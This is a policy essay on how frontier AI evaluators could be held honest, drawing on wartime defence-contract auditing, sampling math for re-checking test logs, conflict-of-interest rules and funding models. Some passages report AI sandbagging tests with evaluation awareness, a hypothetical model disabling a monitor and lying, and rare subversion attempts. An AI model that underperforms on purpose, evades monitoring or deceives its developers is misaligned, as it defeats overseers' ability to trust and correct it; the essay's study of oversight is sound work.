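Checking timesheets is cheaper. In a floor check, an auditor arrives unannounced, picks employees from a list, confirms that they are at work and asks what they are working on, then later compares their answers with their timesheets. If one employee in ten is charging time to the wrong project, a check of 20 people has an 88 percent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9²⁰). The auditor has to visit employees while they are working, which was hard at dozens of camps in a war zone but would be easy in an AI company's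 office.

An AI company's usage records can be used to check how many test runs an evaluator made, and they are harder to falsify than a timesheet. If an evaluator reports 1,600 attempts and the records show 400, the evaluator would have to explain the difference. But the AI company may welcome the higher number, so a donor or agency would need its own right to see the records.

### Holding back money until the records improve

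When auditors find that a contractor's system for billing, purchasing or recording labour is poor, the government can withhold part of each payment until the contractor fixes it.

The evidence from the wars that withholding payment works is encouraging but thin. The Commission on Wartime Contracting's *Special Report on Contractor Business Systems* (2009) describes how the government withheld up to $40 million from Titan, which supplied interpreters, because Titan's system for recording labour was inadequate. The government returned the money in stages as Titan corrected each fault. Representatives of Fluor, DynCorp and KBR told the commission that withholding motivates contractors to fix problems. DynCorp's chief executive said withholding even a small amount gets a contractor's attention.

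Officials rarely withheld money over faults in a contractor's business systems. The decision belonged to the Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA), which administers contracts. In the commission's comparison of ten KBR systems, DCMA overruled every negative finding by the Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA). Both agencies reviewed the same KBR purchases from 2007 and found the same faults, but DCMA approved the purchasing system and DCAA did not. DCMA often treated a contractor's plan to fix a fault as if the fault were already fixed. A senior DCMA official also doubted that the agency could withhold money under a cost-plus contract unless a clause allowed it or someone could link the fault to a particular cost.

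DCMA had 102 staff reviewing purchasing systems in 1994 and 14 in 2009. The Pentagon later adopted a standard clause requiring officers to withhold 5 percent of payments for serious faults in one system, and up to 10 percent for faults in several.

An AI evaluator's contract could include the same clause. If the evaluator bills $500,000 a month and fails to keep complete test logs, the client could withhold 5 percent, or $25,000 a month. After four months, the evaluator could recover $100,000 by fixing its logs.

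But an AI company could use the withholding clause to punish an unwelcome finding, for example by claiming that the evaluator's records are inadequate soon after reading a critical draft. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, said that no payment should depend on an evaluator's findings. A withholding clause meets that condition if it covers only the records and someone other than the AI company decides whether they are adequate.

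Withholding payment cannot influence an evaluator that takes no fees, such as METR. Transluce is also taking no payment for its pilot at OpenAI, although OpenAI is covering its computing costs. A donor could withhold part of a grant, but the evaluator's reputation would probably be a stronger incentive.

### Following the work to subcontractors

Subcontractors provided more than 70 percent of LOGCAP III services in the war zone, according to the Commission on Wartime Contracting, so an auditor who saw only KBR's books missed most of the work. Federal contracts require the main contractor to put a clause in certain subcontracts, including cost-plus ones, that lets government auditors examine the subcontractor's own records. The auditors normally have no such right over a fixed-price subcontract awarded in genuine competition, because competition is supposed to keep the price fair.

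An AI evaluator might subcontract to freelance hackers, biologists or people who grade a model's answers. Its client could demand the same audit rights over these subcontractors. Checking their invoices would be straightforward, but it is more useful to check their work. If a freelance biologist judges 500 answers harmless, the auditor should be able to read those answers as well as the biologist's bill.

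Evaluators also use AI models for much of their grading, and a model can make the same mistake thousands of times. *Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, advises evaluators to compare automated grades with human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that evaluators who automate their grading may gradually come to test whatever a machine can score.

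### From cost records to test records

Defence auditors can reconstruct a bill from timesheets, receipts and contracts. A second evaluator needs equivalent records of the tests to reconstruct a safety finding.

| Cost record | Equivalent test record | What a second evaluator could check |
|---|---|---|
| Timesheets and receipts | Full logs of every run, including abandoned ones | Did the tests happen? |
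| Quantity billed | Number of runs, attempts per task and token budget | Does the report count every run? |
| Description of the goods | Model version, settings, tools and safeguards | Did the evaluator test the model that the company released? |
| Order and acceptance form | Prompts, tasks and scoring rules | Do the scores follow from the logs? |
| Contract terms | Access granted and refused, redactions and payments | What could the evaluator not see or publish? |

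To check a result, a second evaluator needs to know which harness the first one used as well as which model, because performance depends on both. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, keeps track of its work and retries failed steps. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long cybersecurity tasks when the harness condensed earlier work so the model could keep using it. A second evaluator with a simpler harness could wrongly conclude that the first had exaggerated the danger.

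The logs should also include the model's reasoning where possible, because scores alone can hide reasons for caution. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if high scores might lead its developers to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model answered almost everything correctly, but in 52 percent of samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of awareness that this was an alignment test. None did in a comparison without those consequences.

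Consistency matters in AI evaluation as it does in accounting. When METR expanded its set of tasks and moved to new testing software, it announced the change and re-evaluated models under the new setup. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends documenting each change to a test, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Without that record, an evaluator could try several scoring rules and report only the most flattering result.

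Several groups have proposed standard contents for such records. *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on 28 earlier works, recommends that reports state who the auditor is, what the evaluation covered, how it worked, what resources the auditor could use, how the process stayed sound and who reviewed it. Transluce will use the AI Evaluator Forum's disclosure standard, AEF-1, to report the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be reproducible. The code is voluntary, but OpenAI has signed it, according to CIO Dive.

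### Re-checking a sample of test runs

Suppose an evaluator runs 20,000 tests of whether a model will help with a cyberattack. The evaluator reports that the model refused every time, but has wrongly marked some harmful answers as refusals. A second evaluator picks tests at random, reads their logs and grades them again without seeing the original grades.

If a share f of the results is false and the second evaluator checks n runs, then:

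chance of finding at least one false result = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| False results | 20 runs checked | 60 runs checked | 300 runs checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 45% | 95% |
| 5% | 64% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 88% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |

At 15 minutes a run and $200 an hour, checking 60 runs would cost $3,000 and checking 300 would cost $15,000. The larger check would cover only 1.5 percent of the tests. The table's figures hold if the second evaluator recognises every false result. If it recognises only four in five, and 5 percent of results are false, the chance of catching at least one in 60 runs falls from 95 to 91 percent.

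Honest graders make mistakes, so one false result does not prove dishonesty. The contract could allow an error rate of up to, say, 2 percent. At exactly that rate, a sample of 300 would contain about six errors on average, so finding 15 would be good evidence that the true rate was above the limit.

Re-reading logs checks the grading but not the test itself. To check the test, the second evaluator has to run it again and allow for chance. Suppose the first evaluator reports that attacks succeed 5 percent of the time and the second gets 9 percent. With 100 attempts each, chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time. With 400 attempts each, it would do so only about 3 percent of the time, so the second evaluator would have good reason to ask for an explanation.

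Checking a random sample also cannot reveal runs that the first evaluator deleted. The first evaluator should number each run before it starts, and the second evaluator should compare the total with the AI company's usage records. Someone other than the first evaluator should pick the sample, and only after the results are final. Otherwise the first evaluator could tidy up the runs it expected the second evaluator to read.

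Re-checks were part of the reforms that made Gujarat's pollution auditors more honest, but they are much worse at catching rare dangers. If a model tries to undermine its safeguards in one session out of 10,000, a random sample of 300 sessions has only a 3 percent chance of including an attempt. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take about 30,000 sessions. To find such rare behaviour, evaluators need to use targeted searches and try to provoke it.

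The second evaluator also needs a precise claim to check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims, an approach borrowed from auditing in other high-stakes industries. At OpenAI, Apollo is testing four claims, which Mowshowitz quotes. One is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, which a second team could check by searching the same records. Another is that training did not incentivise subversion, which two competent teams could disagree about after reading the same training data.

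Access is the biggest practical obstacle. A second evaluator needs the same model and logs, and the AI company may have replaced the model by then. Transluce's agreement gives it raw reasoning and many past transcripts, but bars it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Outsiders will therefore have no published results for those models that they could try to repeat. The full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could commission a re-check. For re-checks to work, AI companies would have to agree in advance to keep old model versions and give a second team access.

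### False claims and the gap in the law

The False Claims Act makes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money liable for up to three times the government's loss, plus a fine for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, but not an honest mistake. An insider can sue on the government's behalf. The case stays secret while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take it over. An insider whose case succeeds normally receives 15 to 25 percent of the money recovered if the department took over, and 25 to 30 percent if it did not.

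If a contractor bills $1 million for work it never did and has to pay triple damages, the insider who reported it could earn between $450,000 and $900,000. At triple damages, cheating loses money on average once the chance of being caught exceeds one in three. A single employee who knows about the fraud could raise the chance above that level, which auditors who sample a few invoices may never do.

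The KBR cases show that lawsuits can recover money, but slowly. The whistleblower's kickback suit took 16 years to settle. In its largest settlement, over materials, KBR paid roughly double the claimed loss instead of triple. Such suits also need investigators, and the FBI and two military investigative services worked on the 2010 suit over armed guards, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

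A private evaluator's report to an AI company normally falls outside the Act because no federal money is involved. If the evaluator bills the company for tests it never ran, the company can sue for fraud or breach of contract. If the evaluator instead calls a barely tested model safe and the company is pleased, neither has a reason to sue. An employee of the evaluator who knows the truth cannot sue under the Act to collect a reward.

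Federal procurement could bring some of these reports within the Act. Suppose an agency will pay for a model only if an outside evaluator has tested it for a certain danger, and the evaluator invents the results. The AI company could be liable if it knew, and the evaluator could be liable for causing a false claim even though the agency never paid it directly. The false statement must be material, meaning capable of influencing the decision to pay. The Supreme Court held in 2016 that if the government pays a contractor in full despite knowing it has broken a requirement, that is strong evidence the requirement was not material. An agency that ignored bad safety reports could therefore weaken its own case, as the Corps did by continuing to order fuel.

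Securities law may apply if a company uses a false safety report to attract investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million, so insiders would again have a financial reason to come forward. But the law protects investors, and a false report could endanger the public without misleading investors about anything that affects the value of their shares.

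State AI laws come closer to addressing the problem. California's frontier AI law, as enacted in 2025, forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from large developers. Developers must also publish a safety framework, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, and follow it. But these duties fall on the developer, not the evaluator. If an evaluator invented a finding and the developer repeated it in good faith, the developer might have a defence and the evaluator would not have broken this law.

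That leaves contract terms, which an AI company and its evaluator can adopt without waiting for a legislature. The terms could require the evaluator to keep its logs, allow a second evaluator to re-run tests, and make the evaluator repay its fee for results it invented. But normally only the parties can enforce a contract, and both may prefer a reassuring report, so the contract would need to give someone else, such as a regulator or a major customer, the right to demand a re-check.

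### Barring a dishonest evaluator

The US government can also stop doing business with a contractor. A suspension is temporary and usually lasts while an investigation or court case continues. A debarment generally lasts up to three years and can follow fraud or a serious failure to perform. Debarment is meant to protect the government from unreliable contractors rather than to punish them, so a company that replaces its managers and reforms its controls may avoid it.

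The threat is credible only if the government can manage without the contractor. The Army gave KBR a place on LOGCAP IV in 2007 while their disputes over LOGCAP III continued. Other companies were bidding by then, but KBR was still running most of the camps.

Debarment would hurt an evaluator such as Accenture, which also sells other services to the government. It would matter much less to a small firm whose only clients are AI companies, because private companies can still hire a debarred evaluator. An industry blacklist could have a similar effect to debarment, but it would be dangerous if AI companies controlled it, since they might exclude evaluators that criticised them. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators with unflattering findings to be protected from retaliatory lawsuits and loss of funding.

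### What happens to insiders who speak up?

Many of these tools depend on an insider revealing what the records leave out. Bunnatine Greenhouse was the top civilian contracting official at the Army Corps of Engineers when it awarded KBR the Restore Iraqi Oil contract without competition. She objected that the contract could last up to five years, and wrote her reservation by hand on the approval document. She said the Corps also bypassed her when it exempted KBR's Kuwaiti fuel supplier from providing cost data.

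In June 2005 she told a panel of Senate Democrats that the KBR contracts were the worst contract abuse she had seen in her career. Two months later the Corps removed her from her post and demoted her, citing poor performance. The government settled her case for $970,000 in 2011, six years after the demotion. The settlement does not establish why the Corps demoted her.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 is harder to judge because less of the evidence is public. The news broke on October 1, with reports that the company had accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). A week later, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni denied wrongdoing in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups.

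ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job. The letter said that Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

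OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly what information they had shared. A company can have good reasons to restrict sensitive information, because details of its security or monitoring could help an attacker, even when an evaluator is entitled to some of it. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had authorised.

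Greenhouse objected to a public contract, and Congress and GAO could demand the documents. The OpenAI researchers worked for a private company, and their dispute was not about a bill to the government. Under the False Claims Act, people who lose their jobs for trying to stop false claims are entitled to reinstatement and double back pay, but the Act probably would not cover the researchers.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* forbids retaliation and says that employees may report to government agencies, including the SEC and California's attorney general. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, has called it the most comprehensive public commitment from a frontier AI company. California's law, as enacted, protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, but it does not cover reports to an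 outside evaluator. An OpenAI employee who reported a serious danger to the attorney general would have clearer legal protection than one who told METR, even if OpenAI had invited METR in.

The three researchers said they feared their dismissals had made former colleagues less willing to speak freely. If so, embedded evaluators would learn less, because they rely on staff to explain records and point out what is missing. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter, published before the dismissals became public, calls for candid one-on-one conversations with staff and for protecting evaluators from retaliation, but not for protecting the employees who talk to them. An evaluator's contract could protect those employees by listing what staff may disclose and barring the company from punishing anyone who stays within the list.

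## Who should choose and pay AI evaluators, and what should government do itself?

An AI company should not choose the evaluator whose report is meant to reassure the public, or control what that evaluator earns. The best-supported alternative is to fund evaluators through a levy on AI companies, and have someone else assign the evaluators and re-check a sample of their work. This resembles the reform that made Gujarat's pollution auditors more honest, although nobody has tried it on frontier AI. Government employees should make any decision with legal force, such as blocking a model's release. But public funding does not guarantee independence. In autumn 2026, staff at the US government's AI testing centre were asked to report informally to the White House.

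### Two rules that keep the checker separate

GAO found faults in DCAA, but DCAA was more independent than most AI evaluators because KBR could not hire it, fire it or cut its budget. Two US purchasing rules protect this kind of independence when a federal agency hires private firms.

One covers organizational conflicts of interest. Contracting officers have to look for these before awarding a contract, and then avoid or reduce the serious ones. They usually take one of three forms:

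- **Impaired objectivity:** a firm would have to judge its own work, or that of a business partner or rival.
- **Biased ground rules:** a firm helps write the requirements for work that it later competes to do.
- **Unequal access to information:** a firm learns something on one contract that helps it win another.

The Iraq oil contract raised the problem of biased ground rules, because KBR helped define a job that it then won. In late 2002 the Army paid KBR to plan the repair of Iraq's oil fields. It then gave KBR the Restore Iraqi Oil contract without competition, partly because KBR already knew the classified plan. The urgency of the war may have justified this.

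The remedy depends on the type of conflict. A firewall, which stops one team from sharing information with another, can deal with unequal access to information. It does little for impaired objectivity, because the firm's financial interest stays the same. If the Commerce Department hired Accenture to evaluate Claude, Accenture would still sell services built on Claude even with a firewall, so the department would do better to hire another evaluator.

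The other rule reserves inherently governmental functions for government employees. Examples include setting an agency's policy, awarding contracts, approving federal licences and deciding whether a contractor's costs are reasonable. Contractors may gather facts and give advice, as long as an official makes the real decision. An official who can't question a contractor's analysis has in effect handed over that decision, which is why the inspector general worried about RCI, whose estimates became the Army's only baseline in the dining settlement.

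Both rules bind federal agencies and do not apply when an AI company hires an evaluator for itself. If the government relied on AI evaluations, the rules would divide the work roughly like this:

| Task | Who could do it for the government | Main conflict to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tests and pass marks | Contractors draft, officials decide | A firm favours methods that it sells |
| Running tests | Contractors or officials | A firm has other business with the AI company |
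| Judging results | Contractors advise, officials check | A firm hopes for more work or future access |
| Deciding on release | Officials only, if the law gives government the power | Officials have a political interest in the answer |

Judging results is the hardest of these to assign. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill from July, counts a model's deception of its developer as a "critical safety incident" only if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A contractor could establish that the model had disabled a monitor and lied about it. Deciding whether this met the legal definition would be an official's job, and the official would need enough technical knowledge to disagree with the contractor.

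### Contractors that hire their own cybersecurity assessors

The government sometimes lets companies choose and pay their assessors. The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) checks whether defence contractors protect sensitive military information. At Level 2, a contractor must meet 110 security requirements, and for many contracts it must hire a private assessor to check its compliance every three years. At Level 3, which covers the most sensitive work, the Pentagon's own assessors do the checking.

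The Pentagon introduced outside assessments because contractors had been giving themselves scores that were too high. MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, gave itself 104 out of 110 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired put the score at minus 142, on a scale that goes down to minus 203. MORSECORP did not correct its official score until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it, and in 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle a False Claims Act case. The consultant gave a paying client a very low score, perhaps because the client wanted private advice rather than a certificate to show others.

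CMMC has several protections against friendly assessors. An accreditation body approves the assessment firms, which must also pass a cybersecurity assessment by the Pentagon. A firm can't assess a contractor that it helped prepare for CMMC in the previous three years. Someone outside the assessment team must review the work. But in January 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department had not effectively implemented its process for authorising assessment firms, which raised the risk of authorising unqualified ones.

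The Pentagon had a practical reason to outsource, since it estimated that more than 76,000 companies would eventually need a private Level 2 assessment, with over 25,000 assessed each year. Only a handful of companies build frontier AI, so a government could choose and pay all of their evaluators. Finding the staff would be harder. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimated that specialised organisations and government institutes probably had only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI safety evaluation.

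FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services, also uses client-paid assessors. A cloud provider traditionally hires an accredited firm to test its security, and the firm has to keep consulting separate from assessment. As the rule on inherently governmental functions requires, federal officials decide whether agencies can use the service, but they rely heavily on the firm's report.

A contractor can deceive even an honest assessor. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former senior manager at a government contractor over a cloud platform used by the Army. Prosecutors alleged that in 2020 and 2021 the manager hid from assessors that security controls were missing, and told colleagues to conceal the system's true state during tests and demonstrations. The charges were wire fraud, major government fraud and obstructing a federal audit.

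Press reports identified the employer as Accenture, which now leads an evaluation of Anthropic. Accenture said it had reported the matter to the government itself, and the indictment did not charge the company. The charges against the manager remain allegations. Changing who pays the assessors would not have prevented the alleged deception, because the manager is accused of deceiving the assessors.

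Brundage and colleagues address this danger with four levels of assurance. The higher the level, the less auditors rely on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out any deception serious enough to change their conclusions. To do this, they might track the company's computing power to look for undisclosed training runs, inspect randomly chosen logs and give employees a protected way to report concealment. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that current practice reached at most the lowest level and that the top two were not yet feasible.

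### The evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations, and METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters. It rules out organisational or financial control by the company being evaluated and requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that those disclosures have gaps. The standard's checklist asks whether staff "simultaneously work" for the company they are evaluating or its direct competitors. Someone who left OpenAI in June and evaluated it in September could truthfully answer no, as could someone with a job offer from OpenAI. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months.

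One of the evaluators in METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but METR still answered no to the checklist question. Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures for this, so METR evidently told readers more than the question required. That is to METR's credit, but a less open evaluator could have met the same standard without disclosing the job talks.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 does not expressly stop a competitor from controlling an evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now working inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still has a stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the arrangement because of it. Nothing public shows that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but OpenAI might reasonably wonder whether Anthropic's interests had influenced a harsh report.

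It would be easy to add a question about the past four years, but banning everyone who answered yes would exclude people that such a small field needs. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could work on a narrow technical part of an audit without leading it. They would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company and require everyone else on the audit to disclose theirs.

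Disclosure cannot remove an evaluator's hope of being invited back. In its September 2026 letter, the AI Evaluator Forum goes beyond disclosure by calling for protected funding, several evaluators at each company who are free to tell the public where they disagree, and prompt, unfiltered communication between evaluators and the company's board.

The letter also says that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company they evaluate. Accenture would seem to fail that condition because it has a joint business group with Anthropic. The letter came out on September 18, the day Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture. Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, and the heads of several evaluation organisations. But nobody can enforce the letter, and it doesn't specify who should pay evaluators.

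### An auditor for the auditors

Brundage and colleagues want a body that could take away a bad auditor's credentials. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the accounting fraud at Enron to oversee the auditors of listed companies. The AI version would be a nonprofit that wrote standards, inspected audits and punished serious violations. Government would approve the standards, and people from outside both the AI and auditing industries would hold a significant share of the board's seats.

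Financial auditing shows why such a body is useful and what it can't do. In 2023 PCAOB inspectors found that in about 46 percent of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. That figure overstates the overall failure rate because inspectors choose many of those audits for looking risky. Still, two decades of inspections had not stopped auditors from issuing opinions without enough evidence, though few people would have known about the problem without the inspections.

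Companies still pay their own auditors under the PCAOB, so an auditor's dependence on a single client is a concern. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10 or 15 percent of an audit firm's fees is considered a threat to the firm's independence. An AI evaluator paid equally by five frontier companies would get 20 percent of its fees from each. It would need at least seven such clients to fall below 15 percent, and there may not be seven. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI might need a higher limit, or evaluators with other lines of work. Other work can create its own conflicts of interest, as Accenture's does.

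The paper does not recommend a particular way of paying auditors, but it calls for progress by the end of 2026 towards alternatives to payment by the companies. The signatories of the White House accord promised to hire their own external auditors by the same deadline. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo, Transluce and other organisations that could gain from more demand for audits, although they did not all endorse every claim.

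Desai, whose company sells accredited assessments, also wants minimum qualifications and independent quality reviews. She warns that expensive requirements could shut out smaller developers. Accreditation could also shut out small evaluators, leaving the work to large consultancies with the most paperwork and business conflicts.

### Licensed private verifiers

Another proposal would create a market of private regulators. In 2023, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, set out the idea with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would decide what outcomes AI companies had to achieve and license private firms to make sure they did. AI companies would have to buy regulatory services from one of these firms, which would compete to find better and cheaper ways of regulating.

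The nonprofit Fathom promotes a version with "independent verification organizations". According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, these would test models as well as check paperwork. Fathom thinks participation should be compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. It takes no corporate donations and relies on philanthropists.

One objection to letting AI companies choose their verifiers is that they would look for the most lenient one, as drivers in New York did with emissions tests. A government could revoke a lenient verifier's licence, but only if it detected the leniency. For that it would need enough technical staff to repeat some of the tests, even though private verification is supposed to supply that expertise.

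Some proposals would give certified companies partial protection from lawsuits, which could make the temptation worse. If a certificate saved a company $50 million in expected legal costs, the company could afford to pay far more for it than the price of an honest test. A company would have to lose this protection if it had misled its verifier or the verifier had ignored its own results.

Lawmakers have taken up several versions of the idea:

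- **California:** SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have created voluntary certification but stalled in 2025, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). In June 2026 its sponsor and the sponsor of another bill, AB 1405, said they were amending the two to work together, as MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026) reported.
- **Virginia:** Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* ordered a study of private verification, including whether a state agency could run a licensing scheme. The report was due by November 1, 2026.
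- **Connecticut:** a law passed in May 2026 authorised a voluntary pilot, according to Fathom.
- **Illinois:** the legislature passed a bill requiring third-party audits of frontier developers. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) noted that the similar laws in California and New York had no such requirement.
- **Congress:** a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require large developers to undergo an audit twice a year and would shield the verifiers from some liability, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

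Under the federal draft, a verifier that found an imminent threat would have to notify the US attorney general, who could ask a court to stop the company. The private verifier would therefore not decide whether to block a model. Fathom reports that the federal AI testing centre would license the verifiers, while IAPP describes them as state-licensed. If the centre did the licensing, pressure on it could affect every private verifier in the country.

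The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys these bills alongside executive actions and industry plans, and cautions that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want to measure. Its companion piece, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), warns that a badly designed scheme could protect AI companies more than the public.

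The centre's example is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change much. Employers largely decided for themselves whether the law covered their software. Researchers checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. An AI company that could decide which of its models counted as "frontier" could avoid evaluation in the same way.

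### A FINRA or an FAA for AI?

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a single standards body funded by the leading AI companies. He based the idea on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under SEC supervision. Companies would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for the body to test for dangerous cyber, biological and deception capabilities, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Formal requirements could follow once the tests had proved reliable.

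Peers reported in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft quickly supported the plan. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, cite a Bloomberg report that within days the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA. Industry money could pay for the expertise that government struggles to hire, and testers at a single body would not have to compete for clients.

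But FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and brokers generally need to belong to it to deal with the public. If five AI companies funded a voluntary body equally, it would lose a fifth of its budget when any one of them left. The body couldn't safely publish a damaging report on a member unless fees were compulsory. Hassabis wants independent experts and people from the open-source community on the board, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026), but their influence would depend on how many votes the companies had.

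Compulsory membership would not guarantee good work either. In 2009 a committee of FINRA's own board found that its examiners had missed chances to uncover the frauds of Bernard Madoff and Allen Stanford. The SEC, which supervises FINRA, had missed them too.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers an agency closer to the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wants a federal agency with the power to block a model's release from the start. Anthropic's June framework combined this with licensed evaluators, pooled funding and safeguards to keep developers from shopping for lenient evaluators. Fathom pointed out that OpenAI's plan that month would have let developers hire their own auditors and given government only an advisory role.

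The choice between these plans matters most when a test result is alarming but uncertain. Suppose an evaluator puts the chance that a model could help someone build a biological weapon at 10 percent. Under OpenAI's June plan, the company would decide whether to release the model. Under Amodei's, a public official would decide, and voters could hold the official's superiors responsible. A private evaluator should not make this decision on the government's behalf, because it depends on how much danger the public should accept as well as on the test result.

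### Can the government's own evaluator be independent?

The Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is the federal testing centre, and it plays a part in the administration's plans for testing frontier models before release. AI companies don't choose its staff or pay their salaries, so on paper it resembles DCAA.

In October 2026 the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

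The next month, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cited two anonymous former government officials who said CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House could change or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money.

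The centre was already weak. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Its director lost the job in April, within days of being hired, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why.

None of this shows that anyone altered a finding. But outsiders can't compare the centre's conclusions with its evidence if it publishes neither. An informal reporting line is also harder to scrutinise, because it may leave no record of who asked for a change.

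A government may want a reassuring report for reasons unrelated to fees. It may be promoting its national AI industry, using the model in its military or trying to avoid blame for approving it. It could also want an alarming report about a company that has criticised the president. DCAA's auditors faced a milder version of this problem when Pentagon contracting officials pressed them to change their findings.

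Congress could require CAISSI to publish its results by a fixed date, with redactions only for security and trade secrets, and let GAO inspect the unredacted files. Congress could also fund the centre several years ahead. Protecting the director from dismissal may be harder. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions, including one on the president's power to remove the heads of independent agencies, have weakened such agencies' ability to provide neutral oversight.

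### Comparing the ways to pay

The Federation of American Scientists' answer is a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors and assign them to AI companies. Companies that opted in would pay a fee to fund the audits. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes a similar pool, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start with money from its members. Each way of paying creates a different risk of bias and leaves a different party to check the bill:

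| Who pays | Who could bias the result | Who would check the bill |
|---|---|---|
| The AI company, directly | The company, by offering or withholding future work | The company, which loses money if it overpays |
| AI companies, through a levy and assigned evaluators | Whoever runs the pool, or companies that control its board | The pool's managers, with outside auditors checking them |
| Government | Officials with political or commercial aims | The agency and government auditors |
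| Philanthropists | Donors with investments in AI or strong views about its dangers | Donors, who often can't see the detailed costs |
| Insurers | Insurers, by neglecting harms their policies don't cover | The insurer, which loses money if it overpays |

A small levy would be enough. If AI companies with combined annual revenue of $50 billion paid 0.1 percent of it, the pool would have $50 million a year, five times CAISI's budget. A company would owe the same amount whether its evaluator praised or criticised it.

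When a pool assigns evaluators, they can't win more work by being lenient with the company. If four qualified evaluators have no conflict with the company and the pool picks one at random for each audit, each has a 25 percent chance of getting the next job, however harsh its last report was. If the company could choose, a lenient evaluator might have a 60 percent chance. The company would also have to give the assigned evaluator full access, because otherwise it could punish a critical evaluator by refusing to answer questions.

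An opt-in fee has a serious weakness, because companies with the most to hide have the most reason not to pay it. The pool's managers could also become too friendly with the industry, or keep assigning work to organisations they already know. Publishing the assignment rules and letting a government auditor check the draw would make favouritism easier to spot.

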